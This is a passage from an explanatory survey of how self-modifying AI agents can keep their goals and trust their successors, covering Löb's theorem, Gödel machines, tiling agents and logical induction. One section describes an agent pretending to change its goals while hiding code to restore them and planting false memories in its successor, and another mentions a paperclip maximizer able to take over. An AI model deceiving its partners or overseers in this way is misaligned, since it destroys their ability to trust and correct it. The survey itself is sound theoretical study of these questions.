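Whether an agent's utility function is self-consistent can depend on the utility functions of other agents. Miller and colleagues consider two agents who must agree on how to split $100 or get nothing. An agent that visibly hated getting less than $80 would probably get $80, but two such agents would get nothing. Suppose two ordinary agents would split the money equally. An agent facing an ordinary opponent would then make more money by adopting this hatred ($80 instead of $50), but an agent facing an opponent that already has it would make more by staying ordinary ($20 instead of nothing).

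If both agents must decide at the same time and neither knows what the other will do, they are in equilibrium when each adopts the hard function with 60% probability. Each then expects $32, less than the $50 each would get if neither could rewrite itself.

Miller and colleagues also speculate about many AIs competing so fiercely that any small disadvantage is fatal. They argue that the survivors would give up almost all of their original goals in favour of whatever best influences other agents, and might even converge on the same utility function. Their argument assumes that the AIs fail to coordinate, and Miller and colleagues stress that convergence is only a possibility. As in the $100 game, the best function may depend on which functions the others have, so a mixture of functions could survive.

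An agent that agrees to change its goals as part of a bargain can also end up opposing its original goal. In one example, a paperclip maximizer and a thumbtack maximizer form an alliance, and each changes its utility function to value both objects equally. They then meet a powerful agent that loves thumbtacks, hates paperclips, and threatens war unless they adopt its goal. They agree because they expect peace to bring enough extra thumbtacks to make up for losing all the paperclips. The original paperclip maximizer now wants to get rid of paperclips, although it approved each change by the function it had at the time. Miller and colleagues suggest that its first change should have included a clause against any later change that would be worse by its original function. Its allies would want assurance that such a clause didn't also make its new concern for thumbtacks easier to erase.

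The agent would serve its original goal even better if others only *believed* that it had changed permanently. It could hide a program in its code that will later restore its old utility function, and then change the function. Its successor won't want to go back, so the plan works only if the successor doesn't find the program. The successor therefore has a reason to spend resources searching its own code, and in the story by Miller and colleagues it even suspects that its past self gave it false memories. The predecessor may have deliberately made the successor's self-model wrong. Other agents can anticipate the trick, so they will trust any change less, and the agent has less to gain from making one.

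### Binding the act or building another machine

Perhaps an agent can get these benefits without changing its goal. In the game with Alice, it could give the reward to a third party with instructions to pay her if she is nice. The agent gets 7, just as it would by rewriting itself.

Leaving a deposit with a third party works if the agent can specify the promised act in advance and put it beyond its own control. The paperclip maximizer's programmers fear countless things it might do later, and it can't leave a deposit against all of them. An agent that keeps its old goal also keeps trying to recover its deposit, so the third party has to be able to resist it for as long as the promise lasts. Binding the act also doesn't help against the villain with the scanner, because the villain doesn't respond to what the agent does.

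Reputation is a weaker form of the same solution. An agent that repeatedly meets the same partners may keep its word so that they will keep trusting it. Miller and colleagues point out that a single betrayal may be worth more to the agent than its reputation. They add that an agent that can rewrite itself has less to lose, because it could win back trust after a betrayal by changing its utility function, so its partners should trust its reputation less from the start.

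The agent could also leave itself unchanged and build a second machine with a goal that others trust. But if the paperclip maximizer could still take over, the programmers would have as much reason to turn it off as before. If it handed its power to the new machine, that machine would be its successor in the sense used here, and would both serve the programmers and make paperclips. The original function would survive only in a machine that could no longer do much to pursue it, so the function would be no more stable than if the agent had rewritten itself.

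A second machine is more useful to an agent that values staying as it is. A robot that gave itself 50 points for having its present utility function could keep the function and the points while the new machine won the games, but it would still have to give the new machine a goal. Suppose that goal were "whatever my builder's utility is", and the builder's utility depended partly on the new machine's. The two would then be in the same position as Red and Blue, and their goals would be well defined only if the weights allowed a solution.

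## Trusting a successor by proof

Suppose the chess robot's goal is clearly defined, nobody else responds to it, and the robot is considering a successor with exactly the same utility function. The robot may still be unable to approve the successor. Two agents can both want to win and disagree about which moves win, so the robot also has to judge whether the successor will reason well. If the robot requires a proof that a successor will do well, which might seem the safest policy, a theorem of logic prevents it from approving one that reasons by the same rules.

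### The Gödel machine

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a hypothetical computer that can rewrite any part of its software, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful. It runs one program that deals with the outside world, for example by playing chess, alongside another that searches for proofs. The proofs start from axioms, which the machine accepts without proof. The axioms describe its hardware, initial program, utility function and whatever it knows about its environment.

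The search looks for a new program together with a proof of a "target theorem":

$$u(\text{switch to the new program now}) > u(\text{keep the present program})$$

Here $u$ is expected utility under the machine's current utility function, which can include a penalty for computation. When the machine finds such a pair, it runs the new program, which may replace everything, including the proof search.

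The right-hand side includes any improvements the present program would later find. Suppose a patch would raise the robot's wins from 100 a year to 110 but end the search, which would otherwise soon find a patch that raises them to 120. The target theorem is false for the first patch, so a machine with true axioms can't prove the theorem and keeps searching. Schmidhuber concludes that every rewrite the machine makes is globally optimal, in the sense that making it is better than waiting for another. Like a realistic agent, the machine won't adopt a bogus utility function that assigns huge rewards, because it judges every rewrite by its present utility function.

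Schmidhuber's theorem assumes that the axioms are consistent, meaning that they never lead to a contradiction. The machine also needs its theory (the axioms and the rules for deriving theorems from them) to be *sound*, meaning that everything the theory proves is true. A consistent theory can still prove something false, and a false target theorem could lead the machine to a harmful rewrite.

Some rewrites are easy to justify. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, the machine starts with a very slow planning program in a world where it gets the most reward by pressing a lever repeatedly. A short proof shows that it should switch to a successor program that only presses the lever, and the machine can predict everything that successor will do.

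Schmidhuber also suggests that it may be easy to prove the value of doubling the speed of part of the proof search. That seems less obvious. A faster search lets the machine rewrite itself sooner, but this helps only if the later rewrites are improvements, which the machine would also have to prove.

### Judging choices one can't foresee

*Vingean Reflection* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2015) discusses how an agent can reason reliably about its future versions, even if they are far more intelligent. The name refers to the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who found that he couldn't write realistic characters much cleverer than himself. If the chess robot could predict every move of a stronger player, it could play those moves and would be just as strong. The robot therefore has to judge a stronger successor by what the successor is trying to do and how it decides, without knowing what it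 will decide.

In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied this problem for agents that act only on proofs. Agents "tile" if they approve of successors of the same kind, which in turn approve of their own successors, like identical tiles covering a floor.

Fallenstein and Soares describe a simple agent of this type in their 2014 paper. It has a default action for every situation, such as doing nothing, and a clever component, the suggester, that it doesn't fully trust. The suggester can propose another action if it supplies a proof, in some theory $T$, that the action's expected utility is at least as high as the default's. If the agent checks the proof and finds it valid, it takes the proposed action. Otherwise it takes the default. As long as $T$ is sound, the agent never does worse in expectation than its default.

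Suppose the suggester now proposes installing a successor of the same design, with its own default and its own suggester. The robot would like to reason as follows:

1. The successor will take either its default action or an action that $T$ proves to be at least as good.
2. Whatever $T$ proves about such actions is true.
3. So the successor will always do at least as well as its default.
4. Installing the successor and then following its default would be at least as good as taking my own default now.
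5. So installing the successor is at least as good as taking my default.

The robot can establish step 1 by reading the successor's code. Step 4 is a claim about the environment and the two defaults, and Fallenstein and Soares assume that $T$ can prove it. Step 2 is the problem. The robot's designers believe it, since otherwise they would have no reason to trust the robot. But the robot acts only on proofs in $T$, so it needs a proof *in $T$* that what $T$ proves is true.

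Keeping its current code is also a choice of successor, so the robot needs step 2 even to show that it will do well without changes.

### Löb's theorem

The logician Martin Löb proved in 1955 that step 2 is almost never available. His theorem covers any theory $T$ with enough arithmetic to describe its own proofs. For any statement $C$, such a theory can prove "if $C$ is provable in $T$, then $C$ is true" only if it also proves $C$ itself.

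To see why, let $C$ be the claim that a certain patch is safe, and suppose $T$ proves "if $C$ is provable in $T$, then $C$ is true". A logician can use the same technique that lets a program construct its own text to construct a sentence $L$ that amounts to "if $L$ is provable in $T$, then $C$ is true".

1. Suppose that $L$ is provable. Checking a proof is a mechanical task that $T$ can describe, so the statement "$L$ is provable" is provable too.
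2. $L$ and "$L$ is provable" together imply $C$, so $C$ is provable. Nothing so far goes beyond elementary facts about proofs, so $T$ can prove the result: if $L$ is provable, then $C$ is provable.
3. By assumption, $T$ proves that if $C$ is provable, then $C$ is true. Together with step 2, this means $T$ proves that if $L$ is provable, then $C$ is true.
4. But the statement that $T$ has just proved is $L$. So $L$ is provable, and $T$ can prove that it is.
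5. From steps 3 and 4, $T$ proves $C$.

If the robot could prove in $T$ that a proof of safety guarantees safety, it could use that to prove that the patch is safe, even if the patch were dangerous. The agent in the five-and-ten problem takes the same kind of step when it "proves" that it should take the $5 note.

If $C$ is a falsehood such as "0 = 1", then "if $C$ is provable, then $C$ is true" means that $T$ never proves 0 = 1, so $T$ is consistent. By Löb's theorem, a theory that proves its own consistency also proves 0 = 1. Therefore no consistent theory of this kind can prove its own consistency, which is Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

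Limiting the robot's trust in $T$ to claims such as "this action is at least as good as the default" doesn't solve the problem, because Löb's theorem applies to each claim separately. If $T$ proved, for each claim of this form, that the claim is true if $T$ proves it, then $T$ would prove all of them. As Fallenstein and Soares point out, the default would then provably be the worst of all possible policies, and the suggester could justify any action.

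### What the agent lacks

This difficulty is known as the Löbian obstacle, and more information about the successor wouldn't remove it. The robot may have the full text of its own program and the successor's, and know that both have the same utility function and run on perfect hardware. It can then prove that the successor will take an action only after finding a valid proof that the action is good. But it can't conclude that the action will be good, because it has no proof that the conclusions of such proofs are true.

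This robot keeps its utility function but rejects some successors that would serve its goal better, as does any robot that installs only changes it can verify.

The designers could tell the robot to accept any successor that acts only on proofs in $T$. A chain of such robots could continue indefinitely, but each would be following a rule about how successors must reason rather than working out what serves its goal. The rule would also exclude a successor that used a better theory, or one that reasoned well without proofs.

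Schmidhuber isn't troubled by limits of this kind. A Gödel machine ignores any rewrite whose usefulness it can't prove, but he argues that humans couldn't do much in such a case either. That reply is less convincing for the Löbian obstacle, because someone who believes that $T$ is sound can approve the successor by the five steps above. Humans do better here because they accept an assumption that $T$ can't prove, although they would be in the robot's position if they tried to prove their own reasoning sound.

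### A ladder that runs out

Löb's theorem prevents a consistent theory from proving that whatever it proves is true, but a theory can prove this about a weaker one. Let $T_0$ be ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. Let $T_1$ be $T_0$ with added axioms stating that whatever $T_0$ proves is true, construct $T_2$ from $T_1$ in the same way, and so on. A robot that uses $T_7$ can carry out the whole five-step argument for a successor that uses $T_6$.

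That successor can approve one that uses $T_5$. After seven rewrites the robot uses $T_0$, and it can't justify another rewrite in the same way. Starting at $T_{1000}$ only postpones this. Each successor also accepts fewer axioms than the robot that built it, so, oddly, a successor that is supposed to be cleverer may be unable to prove the value of some good actions that its predecessor could have justified.

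### The button that nobody presses

The ladder would not run out if every version could trust the next without limit. Fallenstein and Soares use a simple example to show what would go wrong. An agent wants a certain button to get pressed and doesn't care when. At each step it can press the button or do nothing, in which case its next version, with the same code, faces the same choice. It reasons:

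> If I don't press the button now, at the next step I will either press it or have proved that it will get pressed anyway. Whatever I prove is true, so the button will get pressed either way, and I don't need to press it now.

In the procrastination paradox, an agent that wants a button pressed does nothing because it trusts its next version to make sure that happens. Every later version reasons the same way, so none of them ever presses it. Each version is right about the others' code and goal. Its mistake is to base its confidence that the button will be pressed entirely on the next version's confidence.

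An agent that uses plain ZFC can't carry out this reasoning, because it can't prove that what it proves is true. It can prove that pressing the button works, so it presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares therefore see the Löbian obstacle as the way ZFC avoids the paradox, and they warn that a solution to the obstacle must not bring the paradox back.

Using a different theory for each version doesn't help if each still trusts the next about everything. Yudkowsky (2013), in *The Procrastination Paradox*, reports a theorem by Herreshoff, Benja Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong about endless series of theories that all include the standard axioms for whole numbers. If each theory proves that the next one is sound, all of them have only *nonstandard* models. A model is a collection of objects for which all of a theory's theorems are true. A nonstandard model contains 0, 1, 2 and so on, plus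 extra "numbers" larger than all of these.

Such theories can be consistent, but they aren't true of the ordinary numbers. A robot that used one could prove that someone presses the button at some step, even though nobody presses it at step 1, step 2 or any later step. Consistency alone doesn't rule out this kind of error, which is why a Gödel machine needs sound axioms.

jessicata, a commenter on LessWrong, calls the problem one of infinite buck-passing and suggests that discounting may solve it. With a discount factor of 0.9, if pressing the button now is worth 1, pressing it later is worth at most 0.9, so the agent has a reason to press it at once. But discounting changes the goal. Someone who discounts must think that there is some number of steps for which it would be almost as good for a wonderful civilization to last that long and then die as to last forever, and jessicata isn't sure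 that this is what we want.

### Trust with limits

Between ZFC's complete lack of trust in itself and the unlimited trust that leads to the paradox, there are theories that trust themselves or their successors in a restricted way. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff considered a single theory, here called $T_K$, with a parameter $K$ that stands for the number of steps remaining. Besides ordinary axioms, $T_K$ has one for every statement $\varphi(K)$:

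$$\text{if } K > 0 \text{ and } T_K \text{ proves } \varphi(K), \text{ then } \varphi(K-1) \text{ is true}$$

So $T_K$ trusts its own theorems, but only with one step fewer to go.

The new axioms are true whatever number $K$ stands for, provided that the ordinary axioms are. If $K$ is 0, they are trivially true. If $K$ is 1, they require only that the theorems of $T_K$ hold with 0 in place of $K$, which they do because all the axioms are true for 0. The theorems therefore also hold for 1, which makes the axioms true for 2, and so on. This doesn't conflict with Löb's theorem, because $T_K$'s guarantee of its own theorems applies only if $K$ is above 0, which $T_K$ can't prove.

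Suppose the robot acts only if $T_K$ proves that nothing will go wrong in the next $K$ steps, and it is considering a successor with the same rule and theory. If $K$ is 0, there is nothing to show. Otherwise, the robot checks that the present step is safe. The successor will act only on a proof that the following $K$ steps are safe, and by the new axioms at least $K-1$ of them are. Together with the present step, that makes $K$ safe steps, so the robot can approve the successor, which can approve its own successor by the same argument. Since every theorem holds for every value of $K$, the robots stay safe for any number of steps.

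This approach also avoids the problem with the button. If the robot left the button to the next version, it could prove only that someone will press it if $K$ is above 0. That doesn't prove that someone will press it, so the robot presses it itself. For the same reason, though, the robot can't hand over a task that a successor should finish at some unspecified time. $K$ also doesn't correspond to anything in the world, since the robot has no particular number of steps remaining, and it isn't obvious why a sensible agent would reason as if it did.

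Fallenstein and Soares think another result is more promising. There is an infinite series of sound theories in which each theory trusts the next, but only about claims of the form "at every step, such-and-such holds", where a program can check each step. An example is the claim that an AI never destroys the world. If a claim like this is false, it fails at some particular step. But no amount of waiting can refute "someone will eventually press the button", so the trust doesn't extend to the kind of claim behind the procrastination paradox. The theorem that Yudkowsky reports doesn't apply to such limited trust either. Because the series never ends, an agent can justify any number of rewrites.

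With discounting, comparisons of expected utility also take this form. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and the robot claims that a change is at least as good as its default, when it is really worse by 0.2. Everything after the first 44 steps is worth less than 0.1 in total, so the default would stay ahead even if the change earned the maximum at every later step and the default earned nothing. The first 44 steps are therefore enough to refute the claim, and a smaller shortfall would only take more steps. So a change is at least as good as the default if and only if no finite number of steps refutes that claim, provided that a program can compute the utilities and discount factors exactly. Fallenstein and Soares say that this lets their agent approve successors of its own design, but they don't give the full proof.

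### Does a sensible agent need proof?

An agent that insists on proof might seem to create the problem for itself. People trust surgeons, employees and their future selves without proving anything about them, and nobody can prove much about the physical world.

An agent can use proof even when it is uncertain about the world. Schmidhuber's axioms include those of probability theory, so his machine can prove claims about expected utility without proving what will happen. Fallenstein and Soares concede that formal logic is a poor tool for reasoning about the physical environment, but they defend it as a natural tool for reasoning about source code. They expect a self-improving agent to use some form of formal logic whenever it wants very high confidence in a property of its successor.

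An agent that often modifies itself needs very high confidence in each change. If it will make a million changes and wants a 99% chance of keeping its goal throughout, the risk from each change can be at most about 1 in 100 million. To be 95% confident of that by testing, it would need about 300 million independent trials without a failure. A proof could provide that confidence without those trials, but only if its axioms describe the hardware correctly, and the chance that they don't may well be greater than 1 in 100 million.

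Giving up proof also doesn't automatically remove the difficulty, which arises whenever the agent with the button trusts its later reasoning enough, however it came by that trust. Fallenstein and Soares mention a system by Paul Christiano and others that replaces proofs with probabilities and runs into almost the same procrastination paradox.

Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, study tiling with agents that maximize expected utility. They write that Löb's theorem created serious obstacles for the logical approach, but credit Armstrong with noticing in 2013 that the theorem doesn't stop agents who reason probabilistically from approving of their successors. Armstrong didn't show that such agents do approve of them.

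Abram Demski has since lost interest in the proof-based approach. He thinks results about probabilistic agents can be strong enough while relying on devices that look much less suspicious than those in the logical solutions. He also thinks it is a mistake to demand a proof that every action is safe. He would rather prove, under the most reasonable assumptions possible, that a system as a whole has certain safety properties and passes them on to its successors, and then check what happens when those assumptions are slightly wrong. He still expects reasoning like Löb's to help explain how agents can cooperate.

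## Trusting a successor by probability

Löb's theorem stops a robot that acts only on proofs from relying on everything its successor will prove. A robot that reasons in probabilities needs a different rule, about how far to rely on what its successor will believe. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed one in 1984, the *reflection principle*. If you suppose that your later self will believe a claim $A$ to degree $r$, then on that supposition you should believe it to degree $r$ now:

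$$P_{\text{now}}\left(A \mid P_{\text{later}}(A) = r\right) = r$$

Suppose the chess robot will analyse a position overnight, and it thinks it is equally likely to end up 90% or 30% confident of winning. By this principle, it should be 60% confident now.

### When to believe one's later self

The standard counterexamples involve drugs and forgetting. If a woman knows that a drug she has just taken will soon make her certain that she can fly, she shouldn't conclude that she will be able to fly.

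In the other case, a man is eating spaghetti. A year from now he will have forgotten this meal, and because he eats spaghetti one night in ten, he will be 10% confident that he ate it on this date. Knowing this gives him no reason to doubt what is on his plate, because his later self will reason correctly but have less evidence. So the principle is safe only for an agent that knows its later self will keep its evidence and respond properly to anything new.

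A patch can act like the drug. Suppose the robot thinks a position has a 50% chance of being won. If a patch works, the successor will find out for certain whether the position is won. If the patch is faulty, the successor will be certain that every position is won. With a 10% chance of a fault, the robot should be only 91% confident that the position is won when the successor is certain of it. If the robot wrongly put the chance of a fault at 1%, it would be 99% confident. How much the robot should trust the successor depends on how the successor forms its beliefs, so a mistake in the self-model makes the robot misjudge the position.

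### Describing one's own probabilities

An agent that uses the reflection principle needs beliefs about beliefs, including its own, and these beliefs cannot be perfectly accurate. *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, an online post, illustrates this with a probabilistic version of a Gödel sentence, which amounts to "You assign this statement a probability less than 30%." An agent that always knew its own probabilities exactly would contradict itself whatever probability it gave this sentence. If it gave the sentence less than 30%, it would be certain that the sentence was true and so give it 100%. If it gave the sentence 30% or more, it would be certain that the sentence was false and so give it 0%.

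Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász showed in 2013 that an arbitrarily small error is enough to avoid the contradiction. For any sentence $\varphi$ and any fractions $a$ and $b$, they require that

$$a < P(\varphi) < b \;\Rightarrow\; P\left(a < P(\text{“}\varphi\text{”}) < b\right) = 1$$

The $P$ inside the brackets is a symbol in the agent's own language for its probabilities. The robot can now give the troublesome sentence exactly 30%. It is certain that this probability lies between 29.99% and 30.01%, and in any narrower range around 30%, but it can't tell whether the probability is slightly below 30%. It gives that a 30% chance, as it should, which matches the probability it gives the sentence. Reflective oracles use the same kind of freedom when they answer borderline cases at random.

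The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's 2013 announcement, *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper*, calls the result a "loophole" in a theorem by the logician Alfred Tarski. Tarski proved that a sufficiently expressive language can't define truth for its own sentences. One common response is to treat paradoxical sentences as neither true nor false, but then many ordinary statements about the language become undefined too. *How to Express Self-Referential Probability* uses probabilities instead, which let the agent still say a lot about such sentences, though it may be able to say only that a sentence's probability lies within a range.

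The 2013 proof shows that suitable probabilities exist but gives no way to compute them. An agent that has them can still make bad decisions, as a reader of the post showed with a version of the five-and-ten problem. Let $G$ be the sentence "the agent gives this sentence a probability below 10%", which must have a probability of 10%. Option A pays \$10 if $G$ is false and nothing otherwise, so it is worth \$9 on average. Option B pays \$5. An agent that is sure to choose B can believe that $G$ would probably be true if it chose A, which makes A look worse than B. These beliefs still satisfy the requirement. The agent's estimate of its probability of choosing A has only a tiny error, but to judge A it has to divide by that probability, which is also tiny, and the error can then be as large as the quantity it is trying to measure.

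### Learning to trust later calculations

Logical induction is a theory of how an agent's probabilities should improve as it thinks for longer. Demski and colleagues use it as their starting point for agents with limited computing power, and credit it to 2016 work by Scott Garrabrant and others. Each day the agent sets prices for shares in a growing number of sentences. A share pays \$1 if its sentence is true, and its price, between \$0 and \$1, serves as the agent's probability for that sentence. An agent is a *logical inductor* if no trader using a reasonably fast program can make unlimited profits from these prices while risking only a limited amount.

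Unlike the 2013 probabilities, these prices can be computed, though extremely slowly. They handle self-reference in a similar way. If each day has a sentence stating that its own price that day is below 30 cents, those prices converge to 30 cents.

Logical inductors satisfy a version of the reflection principle, known as the self-trust theorem. Let $\varphi_n$ be the sentence under consideration on day $n$, $p_n$ a probability and $f(n)$ a later day. Then

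$$\mathbb{E}_n\left[\mathbf{1}(\varphi_n)\, I_n\right] \;\gtrsim_n\; p_n\, \mathbb{E}_n\left[I_n\right], \qquad I_n = \mathrm{Ind}_{\delta_n}\!\left(P_{f(n)}(\varphi_n) > p_n\right)$$

Here $\mathbb{E}_n$ is the agent's expectation on day $n$, and $\mathbf{1}(\varphi_n)$ is 1 if the sentence $\varphi_n$ is true and 0 if it is false. $I_n$ is 0 if the later price is at most $p_n$, rises steadily to 1 as the price rises from $p_n$ to $p_n + \delta_n$, and stays at 1 above that. This gradual switch avoids the paradoxes that an exact threshold would allow. The symbol $\gtrsim_n$ means that if the left side is below the right, the gap tends to zero as $n$ grows. The sentences, probabilities and margins must also come from sufficiently fast procedures.

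Dividing by $\mathbb{E}_n[I_n]$ shows that the agent now gives a sentence a probability of at least about 80%, conditional on later giving it a probability above 80%.

A trader can profit if the robot doesn't trust its future prices. Suppose that on Monday the robot prices a sentence at 50 cents on the condition that Friday's price will be above 80 cents. The trader buys on that condition and, if it holds, sells on Friday for a gain of more than 30 cents. If the robot kept making such mistakes and the conditions kept being met, the trader's profits would grow without limit, which the definition of a logical inductor rules out.

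But the trader's profits are unlimited only in the long run. A logical inductor can misjudge its later self for its first billion days and still satisfy the theorem, because the theorem doesn't specify when the errors become small. Demski and colleagues note that its early beliefs "can be almost anything". The inductor can even be 100% confident of something false, as long as it doesn't keep making the same kind of easily detected mistake. If the robot has to judge an irreversible patch on day 10, the theorem doesn't guarantee that its judgment will be accurate.

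The comparison is also uninformative if the agent thinks the condition is very unlikely. When $\mathbb{E}_n[I_n]$ tends to zero, both sides of the inequality tend to zero, whatever the agent believes about the sentence under that condition.

The theorem also leaves a gap for an agent that rewrites itself, because $P_{f(n)}$ is the price that the *same* program will compute on the later day. That program keeps its record and follows its rules, so the cases of the drug and the forgotten dinner can't arise. A successor with a faulty patch runs a different program, so the robot can't use the theorem to decide how much to trust that successor.

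Even a complete description of the same program's future beliefs is a problem, because a sentence that lists all of a logical inductor's prices on some day is far longer than any sentence it has a price for on that day. Demski and colleagues describe an unpublished proposal by Sam Eisenstat that extends the prices to these long sentences. It requires today's probability for any claim to equal the average of tomorrow's possible probabilities, weighted by how likely each one is. An agent that is certain its beliefs won't change meets this requirement, but then has no way to make sense of learning something new.

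### From beliefs to choices

An agent may trust its later self's beliefs and still want to control that self's choices. Demski and colleagues count an earlier decision-maker as trusting a later one if it doesn't prefer to modify the later one when it can. This trust is relative to a particular set of possible modifications. Their tiling problem is to find conditions under which an agent trusts all its later selves, so that it keeps its properties over time.

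Some agents fail this test even though their later selves have the same goals and reason correctly. In counterfactual mugging, a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for \$10. If it lands tails, the predictor pays the agent \$100, but only if the agent would have handed over the \$10 after heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of $0.5 \times 100 - 0.5 \times 10 = 45$ dollars. After heads, paying only loses money, so an agent following causal or evidential decision theory would refuse. An agent that foresees this refusal has a reason to change itself before the toss.

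Being able to rewrite its own code may not be enough for such an agent to repair itself. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) describes blackmailers who choose victims by reading agents' original source code. An agent that follows causal decision theory could rewrite itself to refuse their demands. But it doesn't, because it reasons that rewriting itself now can't affect what its original code would do.

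Demski and colleagues therefore use *updateless decision theory*, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. An updateless agent takes the action it would have wanted to commit to before it knew what situation it would be in. If $\pi^*(o)$ is its action after observation $o$, the rule is

$$\pi^*(o) = \arg\max_a\, \mathbb{E}\left[u \mid \pi^*(o) = a\right]$$

where "arg max" means the action with the highest value, and the expectation uses the agent's original beliefs and not its updated ones. This agent pays the \$10.

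In a variant of the theory, the agent chooses its whole policy in one calculation. Such an agent has no use for self-modification in a fair world, but Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying because there is no later decision left to trust. Under the original rule, the agent considers one action at a time, so it can fail to coordinate with itself. In one of their examples, an agent presses a green or a red button, forgets doing so, and chooses again. It gets \$10 for green twice, \$5 for red twice and nothing for one of each. If it thinks the other press has less than a one-in-three chance of being green, it presses red.

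### The tiling theorem

Demski and colleagues prove, as their main theorem, that under five assumptions this one-at-a-time agent never strictly prefers a self-modifying action to the best ordinary action.

| Assumption | What it requires | Does it concern knowledge of the later choice? |
|---|---|---|
| Limited self-modification | Each modification fixes the agent's action after exactly one other observation, and that action is not itself a self-modification | No |
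| Fine-grained fairness | Modifying oneself is worth the same as pretending to and then taking the fixed action anyway | No |
| Faith in joint argmax | Supposing that the later action is "whichever one belongs to the best pair of actions" is worth at least as much as the best pair itself | Yes |
| Action coordination | The agent is certain that the later action that looks best on its own is also the one in the best pair | Yes |
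| Knowledge of decision procedure | The agent is certain that it will take whichever later action looks best on its own | Yes |

To see how the proof works, suppose the robot can study or rest tonight, and attack or defend in tomorrow's match. Studying and attacking is worth 8, studying and defending 5, resting and attacking 6, and resting and defending 4. While studying, the robot could also enter a command that forces it to attack tomorrow.

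1. By fairness, entering the command is worth exactly as much as pretending to enter it while studying and then attacking. That is 8.
2. No pair of actions is worth more than the best pair, so the command is worth at most that much. Here the best pair is also worth 8.
3. Now the robot supposes only that tomorrow it will take "the action in the best pair", without working out which one that is. By faith in joint argmax, its best ordinary action tonight is then worth at least 8.
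4. By action coordination, it can replace that description with "the action that looks best on its own tomorrow".
5. It already knows that it will take that action, so the supposition adds nothing and the robot can drop it. Its best ordinary action is therefore worth at least 8 without any supposition, and the command is no better.

The robot trusts its later self because it knows how that self will decide, and it never has to predict that it will attack. The approach by proof was meant to provide this kind of trust. The later choice follows the same rule as the earlier one, so trust doesn't run out after a fixed number of steps the way it did in the ladder of theories.

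The two assumptions that don't concern the later choice are still demanding. Like the modification-independence that Everitt and colleagues assume, fairness excludes a villain who punishes agents for how they think. Here it also requires the agent to be sure that a modification will work as intended. In *Understanding Trust Project Update*, Demski confirms that the paper assumed modifications have known and certain effects. He describes a later paper, *Communication & Trust*, as an incremental improvement in which any action may disrupt the agent's computation.

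The restriction to limited self-modification excludes most of the changes that matter for an agent's goals. The theorem covers changes to what the agent does in one situation, but a new utility function would normally change what it does in many. Demski and colleagues expect future work to loosen this restriction considerably, but not to remove it for agents that learn. An agent can't learn how good a permanent change is by waiting to see all its consequences.

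Of the three assumptions about the later choice, the paper singles out faith in joint argmax as rather strong, comparing it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is. The assumption is also one-sided, since the agent may overestimate its later self. Suppose the robot is sure that it will attack tomorrow, but a weakness in its calculations gives it a 50% chance of defending. Studying is then really worth 6.5, while forcing the attack would have been worth 8. The robot sees no reason to use the command, because it already expects to attack. The assumptions describe the agent's beliefs, so the theorem can show that an agent is content with itself when it shouldn't be.

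The proof also requires probabilities about probabilities. Demski and colleagues suggest the 2013 framework for these, but concede that it can't feasibly be computed. Logical induction is more realistic but works poorly with an updateless agent, which judges everything by its earliest beliefs, because a logical inductor's earliest beliefs are its worst. Demski and colleagues would like an agent that acts as if it had learned from its later thinking whenever that benefits it, but they don't yet know how to build one. They present all their results as mathematical sketches.

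### Knowing the later choice approximately

*Tiling Without Omniscience*, an unrefereed note, weakens faith in joint argmax by allowing an error of $\epsilon$. The robot may now value "the action in the best pair" at up to $\epsilon$ less than the best pair itself. The note's first theorem is that a self-modification can then look better than the best ordinary action by at most $\epsilon$:

$$\mathbb{E}[u \mid \text{modify}] \;\le\; \max_{\text{ordinary } a} \mathbb{E}[u \mid a] + \epsilon$$

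This step is correct. The proof uses faith in joint argmax only once, in step 3. Steps 4 and 5 replace one quantity with an equal one, so they can't increase the error. Suppose the robot in the example is only 90% sure that the best pair contains "attack" and assigns the other 10% to "defend". Studying is then worth $0.9 \times 8 + 0.1 \times 5 = 7.7$, and the command looks better by 0.3.

The bound must hold for every relevant change, because different modifications affect different later choices. A robot that knows its endgame choices to within 0.01 but its opening choices only to within 2 has an $\epsilon$ of 2. The first theorem also requires the other two assumptions about the later choice to hold exactly. When they fail too, the note adds further terms that depend on the probability of failure. The agent has to calculate that probability given each ordinary action it could take, even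 those it would never choose. If the robot believes it would rest tonight only if its circuits were damaged, the extra error could be large even though the damage is very unlikely.

The note then tries to make the error shrink through learning. It uses *boundedly rational inductive agents*, which Caspar Oesterheld, Demski and Vincent Conitzer introduced in 2023. These agents face a long series of decisions, and for each one they choose an option and estimate its reward. They have to meet two conditions:

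- In the long run, their estimates don't exceed their actual rewards on average.
- If some rule for choosing keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent has to keep testing that rule until the results show that it doesn't deliver.

The note has one such rule for each pair of actions, with a promised reward slightly below the pair's true average, so tests can't discredit it. The agent's estimates must therefore rise to about the value of the best pair, and its average reward must keep up with them. So the average amount by which its choices fall short of the best pair tends to zero.

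The robot's average loss can tend to zero even if it never stops making serious errors. Suppose it loses a full unit of utility on rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. It makes 10 such errors in the first thousand rounds and 20 in the first million, so its average loss falls from 0.01 to 0.00002. The falling average is not a reason to trust the robot if any of those errors is irreversible.

The learning argument also needs each pair of actions to come up again and again with the same average reward. One version of the design ensures this by trying every pair endlessly, but less and less often. To avoid irreversible experiments, the agent only pretends to modify itself, then acts as the modification would require. Under the fairness assumption, this is worth the same as really modifying itself, but the agent never tests that assumption. The robot could learn exactly what it is worth to play like its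 patched version without finding out that the patch corrupts its memory.

All of this assumes that the successor uses the same prices as its predecessor. The note leaves open what happens if the successor runs its own logical inductor. According to *Abram Demski*, a profile from the mentoring programme MATS, Demski's recent research is on a similar question, namely when one logical inductor should trust another. One inductor stands for human scientific and philosophical progress and the other for progress in AI.

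### Small errors over many decisions

An error that loses only $\epsilon$ on one decision can still lead to large losses over many. In the simplest case the losses add up, so an agent that loses 0.01 on each of a hundred decisions loses 1 in total. Tětek and colleagues found that discounting can make the total loss much worse for epsilon-optimizers.

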